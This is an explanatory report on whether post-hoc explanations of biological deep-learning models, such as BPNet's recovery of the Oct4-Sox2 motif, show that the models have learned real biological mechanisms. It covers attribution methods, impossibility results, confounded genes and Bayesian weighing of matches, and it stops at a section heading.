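# Do explanations that recover known biology show that a model has learned it?

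## What it means for an explanation to match known biology

Neural networks trained on biological data can predict where a protein will bind on a stretch of DNA, what type a cell belongs to, or which amino acid fills a gap in a protein. Training produces a large set of numerical weights but no stated rule, so researchers usually compute a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the trained network's predictions that leaves the network unchanged. When the explanation agrees with something biologists already knew, which this report calls recovery, researchers commonly conclude that the network has learned the biology. Whether that conclusion follows depends a good deal on what "learned" means.

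The neural network BPNet is a clear example. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) measured where four transcription factors, proteins that bind DNA and turn genes up or down, bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. The four were Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4. The experiment found 147,974 regions with reproducible binding, each a thousand letters long. The group trained BPNet to predict the binding signal at every letter of a region from its sequence, and held out chromosomes 1, 8 and 9 for testing. On those chromosomes, BPNet located the peaks of binding about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did.

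The group then used DeepLIFT to give each letter an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. In a well-studied stretch of DNA that controls the Oct4 gene, high scores fell on letters matching the Oct4-Sox2 motif. A motif is a short pattern with a known function, and this one is the site that Oct4 and Sox2 bind together. Earlier experiments had already found it at that exact spot. Clustering the high-scoring snippets from all regions gave 51 recurring patterns, including the familiar motifs for Oct4-Sox2, Sox2 and Klf4.

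Five years later, Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, trained BPNet again, along with a second network that predicts how open the DNA is to proteins. They recovered the expected Oct4-Sox2, Sox2 and Klf4 motifs from both networks and wrote that both had "learned" them. This wording is common. For example, *WTKO-CNN* (2026), which describes a network that compares normal cells with cells lacking a gene, treats matches to database motifs as a sign that the network "learns biologically meaningful sequence features".

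### The biology and the models

DNA is a long chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Genes are stretches of it that cells copy into RNA, often to make a protein. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same DNA, but they differ because different genes are active in them. Transcription factors control much of this activity. *Interpretable deep learning in single-cell omics* (2024) describes how they bind regulatory stretches of DNA that contain their motifs, and so control their target genes. Drawing an arrow from each factor to each gene it controls gives a gene regulatory network, a directed graph of which genes control which others.

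Researchers can also measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell. They use the activity of some of these, called marker genes, to recognise cell types. Genes that tend to be active in the same cells are co-expressed, whether or not one regulates the other. Proteins are chains too, made from twenty kinds of amino acids. Short stretches of the chain have their own functions, such as holding a metal atom or binding another molecule.

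"Known biology" in this literature mostly means an entry in a database, such as JASPAR or CIS-BP for motifs, Swiss-Prot for proteins, or the Gene Ontology for gene functions. Hanczar, Zehraoui and colleagues (2020), in *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction*, warn that such databases lack much information and may contain errors. An explanation can therefore fail to match because the database is incomplete or wrong.

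Three kinds of model come up often. The first is sequence-to-activity networks, such as BPNet, which take DNA letters and predict a laboratory measurement. Their inputs have grown from 600 letters in Basset (2016), which predicted whether the DNA is open in each of 164 cell types, to a million in AlphaGenome, which predicts 5,930 measurement tracks for human cells. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) report that the model matched or beat the best outside models on 25 of 26 tests of predicting what a DNA variant does.

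Protein language models such as ESM-2 train only on amino-acid sequences, by predicting amino acids that researchers have hidden. Single-cell foundation models train similarly on data from cells. A foundation model is a large model that researchers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Geneformer, a single-cell example, takes each cell as a list of its genes ranked by activity. Neither ESM-2 nor Geneformer receives a list of motifs or regulatory arrows in pretraining, which is partly why finding these inside them seems impressive.

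### How researchers make the explanations

The most direct method is in-silico mutagenesis. Change one letter of the input, run the network again, and record the change in the output. If $f$ is the network, $x$ the original sequence and $x_{i \to b}$ the same sequence with letter $b$ at position $i$, the score is

$$\Delta_{i,b} = f(x_{i \to b}) - f(x).$$

Suppose a hypothetical network outputs the probability that some transcription factor binds, and its output for the six letters ATGACC is 0.80. Each of the six positions has three possible substitutions, so eighteen more runs fill in the following table, whose values are also invented. The last two columns follow *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016), which summarises each position by a loss score (the largest fall in output that any substitution causes) and a gain score (the largest rise).

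| Position | Letter | to A | to C | to G | to T | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | T | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | G | −0.60 | −0.70 | – | −0.65 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | A | – | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | C | −0.40 | – | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 6 | C | −0.01 | – | +0.01 | +0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Changing the G at position 3 to a C lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.10. The loss scores are high at positions 2 to 5 and near zero at both ends, so the explanation is "TGAC". If a database lists TGAC as this factor's motif, the explanation has recovered it. The gain at position 6 suggests that a T there would strengthen the site. Some tools, including *PlantDeepSEA, a deep learning-based web service*, also record the change in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which keeps differences near 0 or 1 from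 looking smaller than they are.

Researchers make larger edits in the same way. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Removing a pattern from its natural surroundings tests whether the prediction needs it, while inserting it into randomised sequences tests whether it is enough. Weilert and colleagues found that the effect of the strongest Oct4-Sox2 sites was about 35% larger in natural surroundings than in random ones, and that the effect of weak sites was roughly three times as large. How much a motif matters to the network therefore depends on the surroundings in which it is tested, and how much it matters in the cell is a further question.

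Changing one letter at a time is also slow. AlphaGenome needs up to a second per variant on one graphics processor, so scoring all three million substitutions in a million-letter input could take about five weeks. The method also misses motifs that have spare copies. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either one is enough for binding, damaging only one leaves the output unchanged, so both copies get a score of zero.

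Integrated gradients deals with both problems. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "nothing there" (a black picture, for an image network), moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the slope of the output along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

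The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference in output between the real input and the baseline. This property is called completeness. For the two spare copies, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their presence (0 or 1) and let $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which is 1 if at least one copy is present. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, both variables equal $\alpha$, and the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - \alpha$. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives 0.5. Each copy therefore scores 0.5, and the two scores sum to 1, as completeness requires.

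The method requires someone to choose a baseline and a path, and for DNA the intermediate points on that path are blends of letters that no cell contains. Several proofs single out the method as the only one that satisfies a given set of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no baseline, which is one reason Hanczar and colleagues chose it for gene activity, where they found a "no information" input hard to justify. They trained a network on 22,310 tissue samples to tell cancer from healthy tissue, and it was right on 95.7% of the test set. The explanation starts from the output and works backwards. If unit $i$ sends the signal $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $z_j$ is the total that $j$ receives, then $i$ gets the matching share of $j$'s relevance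 $R_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

A unit with relevance 3 that receives a signal of 4 from one gene and 2 from another passes relevance 2 back to the first gene and 1 to the second. The total stays the same, so in the original formulation, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the relevance in every layer adds up to the output $f(x)$. In practice, people add a small constant to the denominator because a $z_j$ near zero would make the scores very large, and the sum is then only approximate. DeepLIFT, the method used to compute the BPNet scores, also traces the output back through the network but measures each signal against a reference input.

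Attention weights come ready-made. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each position collects information from the others, and the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network computes for the two positions. It is tempting to treat a large weight from a gene to a distant piece of DNA as a sign that the one regulates the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, describe two prominent examples: the makers of Enformer, a DNA network, averaged its attention over all layers to find DNA that controls a gene, and the Geneformer team used attention to look for the hierarchy of a gene regulatory network. They add that the validity of this practice remains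 under debate. A large weight shows where information came from, and later layers may still throw that information away.

*Genetic Architect* (2016), which used an earlier network with a simpler form of attention, compared the ten letters around the attention peak with known motifs in JASPAR. Of the 57 motifs it could check, 30 matched. The cut-off for a match was loose, though, and allowed up to half of the accepted matches to be false.

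Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explain the inside of a network. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied SAEs to a small version of ESM-2. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activity at one amino acid, then

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ says how active the feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. They turned the 320 units of each layer into 10,420 features and compared each feature with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. Up to 2,548 features in a layer passed their test for at least one concept, against at most 46 of the original units.

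The test was an F1 score above 0.5, which combines precision (how much of the feature's activity is in the right place) with recall (how much of the concept it covers). The score depends on how recall is counted. One feature is active at only two of the hundreds of amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain. If recall is counted by amino acid, it is 0.011 and the F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou count recall by domain instead, which raises the F1 to 1. Their choice is sensible for a feature that detects landmarks, but it makes the label "tyrosine recombinase" much broader than what the feature responds to.

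### From scores to a name

These methods output numbers, which somebody has to turn into a pattern and then a name, such as "Oct4-Sox2 motif". For DNA the usual tool is TF-MoDISco, which cuts out the high-scoring snippets from many sequences, aligns them and averages each cluster. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018) explains why TF-MoDISco works from attributions. Convolutional networks slide small pattern detectors along the DNA, and one motif may be spread over many of them, while an attribution draws on the whole network. Kelley and colleagues instead compared the 300 first-layer detectors of their network, Basset, directly with the CIS-BP database and found that 45% matched a known motif.

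For genes the naming step is a test of enrichment, which asks whether a known concept turns up more often than chance predicts. Take a list of $M$ genes out of $N$, with $K$ of the $N$ known to serve some function. The probability that a random list contains at least $T$ of those $K$ is

$$P(t \ge T) = \sum_{t=T}^{M} \frac{\binom{K}{t}\binom{N-K}{M-t}}{\binom{N}{M}} .$$

If 400 of 20,000 genes serve cell division, a random list of 100 genes will contain two of them on average, and ten or more less than once in ten thousand tries. A list with that many is said to be enriched for cell division genes. Hanczar and colleagues used this kind of test on a list of 593 genes to link one unit of their cancer network to the cell cycle. Researchers label sparse autoencoder (SAE) features similarly, by enrichment or by overlap scores such as F1. Nagai and colleagues call this indirect evidence and consider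 editing the input a more direct test of what a feature represents.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model learned the Oct4-Sox2 motif" can make at least four claims. They come apart in practice, and different evidence bears on each.

The weakest claim is that the model encodes the motif, meaning that someone can read it out of the model's internal activity. In a similar test, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to the activity in BPNet's last convolutional layer, and it predicted how much DNA would close up when a cell loses Oct4 or Sox2. BPNet was trained on binding, not openness, so its activity contains more than its training task required. But the linear model was trained on openness, so the result shows that someone who knows what to look for can extract the information. It doesn't show whether BPNet's own predictions rely on it. A label on an SAE feature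 is the same kind of evidence.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the motif to make its prediction. To test this, researchers alter the input or the model and check whether the output changes. In-silico mutagenesis changes the input sequence, while ablation removes or zeroes part of the model. Kelley and colleagues used a mild form of ablation in Basset, holding one detector at its average output and recording how the predictions changed in all 164 cell types. Attributions are also evidence of use to the extent that they are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes.

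A model can use a motif in a way that doesn't reflect the biological cause. In the Oct4 control region, the Oct4-Sox2 motif also received fairly high scores for the binding of Nanog and Klf4. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues suggest that the motif could be indirectly important for these factors, which may well be right, since transcription factors help each other bind. But a network would produce similar scores if Nanog merely tended to bind in the same regions for unrelated reasons. The motif would then be a correlate, a feature that accompanies the true cause in the training data and can predict the outcome without producing it. The same doubt applies to the cancer network, because tumour cells divide a lot and cell-cycle genes would therefore help to recognise a tumour whether or not they helped start it. Hanczar and colleagues acknowledge that a model searches for correlations, not causes.

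The last claim, that the model predicts correctly when someone alters the motif, has to be tested in cells. Weilert and colleagues edited two letters in a weak Oct4-Sox2 site near a strong Sox2 site. Their network had predicted that the edit would abolish the weak site's contribution to the openness of the surrounding DNA. In the edited cells, that DNA became significantly less open, though the size of the effect differed slightly from the prediction. This is good evidence for one site, but it doesn't show how well a model predicts the effects of the many variants that separate one person's genome from another's. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues list personal genomes as a known weakness of such models, and they have not yet tested AlphaGenome on them.

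A network can encode and use a motif that has no function in the cell. Suppose that TGAC, the invented sequence from earlier, does nothing in the cell but in natural DNA nearly always appears near another motif that the factor does bind. A network trained on natural DNA could rely on TGAC and predict binding very well. Its scores would be the same as in the table above, and a database compiled from the same kind of natural sequences might even list TGAC as the factor's motif. But if someone changed the G to a C in a living cell, the network's prediction would fall from 0.80 to 0.10 while the factor continued to bind as before.

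## The argument from a match to a learned mechanism

The TGAC example shows that the step from a match to "the model learned the biology" can fail even when everything it rests on is true. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The model predicts outcomes well on data that it did not train on.
2. The explanation correctly describes what the model computes.
3. The explanation agrees with biology that researchers already knew.
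4. Therefore, the model works as the biology works.

The first premise is about reliability and the second is about faithfulness. If the conclusion is true, the model has a learned mechanism, which means that its structure corresponds to how the biological system works, so its predictions stay correct when someone alters the system.

Hanczar and colleagues make a similar argument about their cancer network. They averaged each gene's relevance over the test samples that the network called cancer, took lists of the top 100 to 5,000 genes, and compared them with DisGeNET, a large public database of links between genes and diseases. For most list lengths, the top genes included more cancer genes than expected by chance, with a p-value of around 0.05. They wrote that this agreement with biological knowledge "tends to improve the confidence given to its predictions".

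They also used the match to compare explanations. An older method, ranking genes by the average size of their connection weights, gave a weaker match, which they took as a sign that layer-wise relevance propagation produces the more relevant explanation. They had a separate reason to prefer it, since connection weights ignore how active a gene is in a given sample. But if researchers choose an explanation because it matches known biology, the match is no longer independent evidence about the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, add that comparing an explanation with outside annotations tests its faithfulness only if the model already tracks the phenomenon, which means the listed premises partly depend on one another.

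### Whether an attribution describes the model

Faithfulness is hard to establish for a neural network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of the most popular attribution methods can fail badly. The theorem covers every method that is complete (the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, as before) and linear. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over every order of adding the inputs.

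The problem is easiest to see with a single input, because completeness then forces the score to be $f(x) - f(x')$, whatever the model does between the baseline $x'$ and $x$. Suppose a model outputs $4x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the activity of one gene on a scale from 0 to 1 and the baseline is 0. At $x = 1$ the output is 0, as it is at the baseline, so the gene scores 0. Yet lowering its activity to 0.9 would raise the output to 0.36. Now suppose another model's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At $x = 1$ the gene scores 1, but lowering its activity to 0.9 would not change the output.

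Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this is general. For any score and any behaviour near the sample of interest, some model has both. Imagine a user who sees only the score and has to decide whether the model has behaviour 0 (say, it ignores small changes in the gene) or behaviour 1 (it responds to them). Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with behaviour 0, that the user decides correctly, and sensitivity the same for behaviour 1. Then

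$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the user can't do better than random guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user cares about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks is. The inputs must also be continuous, or at least take more than a few values. Gene activity meets this last condition, but a position in a DNA sequence doesn't clearly meet it because it can hold only four letters, so the theorem may not apply to networks such as BPNet.

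It is also a worst-case result, so networks trained in practice may not behave this way. To test this, the group trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and used the scores to predict, for example, whether raising an input would raise the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP were both close to random guessing. The plain gradient did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

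The theorem does not rule out every approach. Most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. Researchers can also skip the attribution, alter the input many times and record what the model does, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In-silico mutagenesis already works this way. An explanation does not have to be exact, either. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations to idealised scientific models, which can teach people something as long as they know where the simplifications are. With enough care and computing time, then, researchers can often ensure that the faithfulness premise holds.

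### What the two checks leave out

Oh and Jin grant much more than this. They ask what would follow if the model were perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful, and they answer that nothing would yet follow about how the phenomenon works. Let $f$ be the phenomenon, $h$ the trained model and $g$ the explanation. Each is an approximation of the one before:

$$f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g .$$

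Researchers measure reliability by comparing the outputs of $h$ with the outcomes that $f$ produces, and faithfulness by comparing $g$ with $h$. Neither comparison uses the causal organisation of $f$, so neither can show whether $h$ shares it.

Their first case is a set of networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Saliency maps, which are attributions for images, highlighted parts of the lungs but also the image edges, the outline of the heart and the markers that show left and right. The markers did drive the predictions. When the researchers swapped the markers between a sick patient's image and a healthy patient's, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, which used different markers. At new hospitals,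 the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was faithful throughout, but only someone who knew what radiologists look for could tell that a marker was a bad reason for a diagnosis.

Comparing the explanation with medical knowledge would have helped here. It helps less when the wrong feature looks medically plausible, as the outline of the heart does because it is real anatomy.

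In the second case, the misleading feature accompanies the disease in every testable population. Oh and Jin suggest the way patients are positioned for the X-ray as an example. One model might use the signs of disease and another the positioning, yet both would make the same predictions on all available data. Adding another hospital either breaks the correlation, which exposes the problem, or preserves it, which leaves the models just as hard to tell apart. A patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person would show which feature each model uses. By assumption, no such patient turns up naturally, so researchers have to produce the case deliberately, for instance by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone the same way.

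The last case has no misleading feature. Two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one follows the same steps as the phenomenon. Similarly, a computer can calculate a factorial in two quite different ways and give the same answer for every number. Reliability and faithfulness are perfect for both models. A scientist who had the right model and believed its explanation would hold a true belief only by luck.

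How much this case matters depends on what the model is for. If "every possible input" includes altered ones, both models correctly predict the effects of those alterations, which is a large part of what biologists want from a learned mechanism. But the inputs cover only some of the ways to alter a cell. A network that takes DNA letters as input could be right about every possible sequence and still be unable to predict the effects of a drug that blocks the Sox2 protein.

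One reply is to build known biology into the network's architecture. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) doubts that generic deep networks represent their targets, but proposes that architectural constraints can make them do so if theory motivates those constraints. Suppose that designers wire a network so that each hidden unit receives signals only from the genes of one known pathway. Oh and Jin would accept that a faithful explanation of this network can describe real biology. But the designers put that biology there, so finding it in an explanation does not show what the network learned in training. Within each unit, the network can also still combine the genes in ways that no cell does.

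Their argument is only about reliability and faithfulness. They allow that other premises, such as independent theory or experiments on the phenomenon, could support a claim about structure, and they leave open what would count as good corroboration. Agreement with known biology is a premise of this kind, so their argument doesn't by itself defeat the inference from a match, but it does make the inference depend entirely on the match.

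### Two genes that are always equally active

A small invented example shows how little the match may add. Suppose that genes B and C are equally active in every cell anyone has measured, and that B alone causes some outcome, which is equal to B's activity. Someone fits a ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

$$\sum_n (y_n - w_B B_n - w_C C_n)^2 + \lambda\,(w_B^2 + w_C^2) ,$$

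where $n$ runs over the cells and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because $B_n = C_n$ in every cell, the predictions depend only on the sum $w_B + w_C$. For a given sum, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal. With plenty of data and a small $\lambda$ the sum is very close to 1, so each gene gets a weight of about 0.5.

In a cell where both genes have an activity of 2, the model correctly predicts 2, with each gene contributing $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Because the model is linear, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply, and integrated gradients and SHAP (with zero as the baseline) agree with each other and with the effect of setting either gene to zero. The explanation matches known biology, because the literature lists B as a cause. C may well appear in the same database entry, since genes that are active together often serve the same function.

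Now silence one gene at a time, and assume that this leaves the activity of the other unchanged:

| Cell | B | C | True outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C silenced | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B silenced | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Silencing C halves the model's prediction but doesn't change the biological outcome. Silencing B eliminates the outcome, but the model predicts that half of it will remain. The conclusion is therefore false even though all three premises are true.

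A different fitting method wouldn't solve the problem. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and so prefers models with few inputs, can't choose between B and C, because the penalty is the same whether the weights are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each. A model with a single input would look simpler, but it might use the wrong input. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, criticise researchers who search for equations in data for treating a short formula as an understood mechanism.

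Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general version of the difficulty and checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. When two inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can't also be stable under retraining. For perfectly symmetric inputs, retraining with a new random seed reverses the order half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions of many separately trained models, which gives a stable answer but would report a tie between B and C, even though the two are not equally important in the cell.

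Real genes are rarely this inseparable. If the data contained enough cells in which B and C differed, the weight would shift towards B. The example is therefore a warning mainly about datasets where such cells are scarce.

### What a well-trained model can support

The model in this example still contains true information. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) set out when researchers may use a model to learn about the world. They first distinguish auditing a model from using it to study a phenomenon, two activities that people often confuse. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves, including on inputs that never occur, whereas a scientist should keep to properties of the model that correspond to something in the phenomenon. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that single weights or units do. For example, the same unit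 in an image network may respond to cat heads, car bodies and bees.

They propose treating the whole model as an approximation of the best possible predictor, which for squared error is the expected outcome given the inputs, $E[Y \mid X]$. Researchers first state their question as a property of the data's probability distribution and check that the best possible predictor would be enough to answer it. They then design a summary of the model that gives the answer, estimate it from data, and calculate the uncertainty. In a worked example on school grades, the answer was precise for students with mid-range marks and imprecise at both extremes, where the data were sparse.

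For the two genes, one such question is what outcome to expect in cells where C has an activity of 2. All of these cells also have B at 2, so the average prediction over them is 2, which is correct. The prediction becomes unreliable when someone sets C to zero while B stays at 2, because no cell in the data has that combination. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that ordinary trained models represent associations and generally can't answer causal questions.

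They list some exceptions. A model's causal structure carries over to the world if the inputs cause the outcome and are causally independent of each other, which co-expressed genes are not. Researchers can sometimes estimate a causal effect by adjusting for the right variables, but to adjust for B they would need cells in which B and C differ. Researchers can also train the model on data from interventions, so that it learns relations that hold up when the system changes. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open how far a correct answer to one question confirms the model as a whole, which is close to asking how strongly a match supports the claim that a model has learned the biology.

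Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), is more optimistic about opaque models. She argues that the limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its target. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque but differ greatly in what anyone can learn from them. One classifies moles as healthy or cancerous from photographs, and its link is strong because extensive medical research already connects the look of a mole to melanoma. Another, called deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It had surprising trouble with diabetes without complications, and its makers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test did little to predict the disease. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions. The third predicts sexual orientation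 from dating-site photographs. Given five images of each person, it picked out the gay man from a pair 91% of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although they noted that the network also used grooming and photographic conventions.

Sullivan thinks that when the link is weak, a model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, which describes a way the phenomenon could arise. Oh and Jin accept this weaker use, provided outside evidence makes the possibility worth taking seriously.

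By this standard BPNet is closer to the mole classifier than to the other two, because earlier experiments had shown that Oct4 and Sox2 bind the motif it recovered. Those experiments are good evidence about the motif, but weaker evidence about whether a particular network responds to it the way a cell does. Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* illustrates the difference with a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at low risk of death. The association was real, but it existed because hospitals already gave these patients special treatment. Doctors who used the prediction to plan treatment might have withdrawn the care that kept these patients' risk low.

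### How much a match is worth

A match is some evidence, even if it is not proof, and Bayes' theorem gives a way to say how much. Let $L$ be the hypothesis that the model learned the mechanism and $K$ the hypothesis that it learned only a correlate. Then

$$\frac{P(L \mid \text{match})}{P(K \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid L)}{P(\text{match} \mid K)} \times \frac{P(L)}{P(K)} .$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the model learned the mechanism divided by the probability of a match if it didn't. Researchers who report a match are usually thinking of the first probability.

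Suppose, for illustration, that a match appears 95% of the time if the model learned the mechanism and 80% of the time if it learned only a correlate. The likelihood ratio is then $0.95/0.80 \approx 1.19$, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had learned the mechanism should raise that to 54%. Suppose also that models with the mechanism pass a control, such as a test on cells with silenced genes, 95% of the time, while models with only a correlate pass it 10% of the time.

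| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match alone | 1.19 | 54% | 23% |
| Control alone | 9.5 | 90% | 70% |

If the two results are independent, both together take 50% to 92%, so almost all of the work comes from the control.

The 80% figure may not be too high for broad categories. A cancer classifier would favour cell-cycle genes even if they were only correlates, and a database of cancer genes would probably contain many of them. The figure should be lower for a precise match, because fewer correlates would lead a network to pick out the exact letters of the Oct4-Sox2 site at a spot where experiments had already found it. If researchers keep changing the method, the cut-off or the database until something fits, a match becomes nearly certain under both hypotheses and the likelihood ratio approaches 1.

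The starting probability is also open to dispute. Some philosophers think good prediction should already raise it, by analogy with the "no miracles" argument that scientific theories' success would be a miracle if they weren't roughly true. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) defends a cautious version for AI, using the weather-forecasting network GraphCast as its example. It claims that predictive success supports the existence of hidden "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about anything. This may be a good reason to think an accurate network contains some orderly structure, but it gives little help in choosing between B and C, because a model that used C would predict equally well.

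### Many matches at once

Perhaps the best defence of the inference is that matches often come in large numbers. One match could be a coincidence, but correlates are a less likely explanation when a network recovers dozens of known motifs, each in the right place. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. With the illustrative ratio of 1.19, ten independent matches raise an even prior to about 85%, and twenty raise it to about 97%.

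This result depends heavily on the matches being independent. Suppose ten cell-cycle genes rise and fall together. A network that uses one of them as a correlate will probably give high scores to the other nine, and all ten will match the database. If the nine extra matches would follow from the first under either hypothesis, the probability stays at 54%.

Agreement between explanation methods has a similar limit. The philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech suggested that if several methods pick out the same inputs, researchers need to know less about how the model works. Sullivan agrees and recommends comparing different models too. Both comparisons are sensible and help establish faithfulness. But in the two-gene example, all the methods agree that B and C matter equally to the model, and they would still agree if someone refitted it to the same cells a hundred times.

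A match is stronger evidence that a model has learned a mechanism when it comes from data with different correlations, such as data from another tissue or species where B and C are no longer active together. BPNet's matches are stronger evidence than those in the cell-cycle case, because it recovered different motifs for proteins that the experimenters had measured separately. But all the measurements came from one cell type, where these proteins tend to bind in the same regions.

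### When no match appears

A missing match doesn't show that the model failed to learn the biology, either. On the figures above, a miss would be stronger evidence than a match. It would happen 5% of the time if the model had learned the mechanism and 20% of the time otherwise, which would lower a 50% prior to 20%. But that result depends heavily on the 95% figure, and a learned mechanism might fail to show up for several reasons.

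One is the attribution itself. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that a score of zero doesn't mean the model ignores an input, as the gene with the output $4x(1-x)$ showed. They mention a study of clinical trials which concluded from scores near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The scores alone couldn't support that conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show it was false.

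Researchers may also miss a motif that the network has learned because they search for a single unit that matches it. That search will fail if the network spreads the motif over many units, each of which also responds to other things. Caraker and colleagues' result implies that when inputs are correlated, one training run may rank gene B first and the next gene C, so a team that checks only the top gene could report a match or a miss depending on the random seed. The database may also be incomplete.

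Suppose that, for these reasons, a model that has learned the mechanism produces a match only 60% of the time, and a model that has learned a correlate produces one 50% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a miss lowers the probability that the model has learned the mechanism from 50% to 44%, and a match raises it to 55%.

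## What published studies check, and an audit on DNA-binding sites

How much a published match is worth depends on how the researchers found it. Suppose an explanation has nothing to do with a motif but happens to land on it in 10% of sequences. If researchers look at $n$ sequences, the probability of at least three hits is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{n}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{\,n-k},$$

which is 59% for 30 sequences and 99.8% for 100. Three good examples picked from a hundred sequences are therefore almost certain to exist whether or not the network learned the mechanism, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

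In 2024, Chen and colleagues warned that researchers might cherry-pick, showing only the stretches of DNA where high scores agree with an annotation, or only the biomarkers that were already known. Chen and colleagues think this usually happens because people want to print their best example, not to mislead. They recommended scoring explanations over the whole dataset, and praised the BPNet team for reporting all 51 of its patterns.

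They listed two other common pitfalls. Many researchers use only one explanation method. But different methods can pick out different top genes for the same task, and the same method can give different scores when rerun or used with different settings. Researchers also sometimes stop at the raw scores, without turning them into patterns that a biologist can recognise.

### What 3,575 papers report

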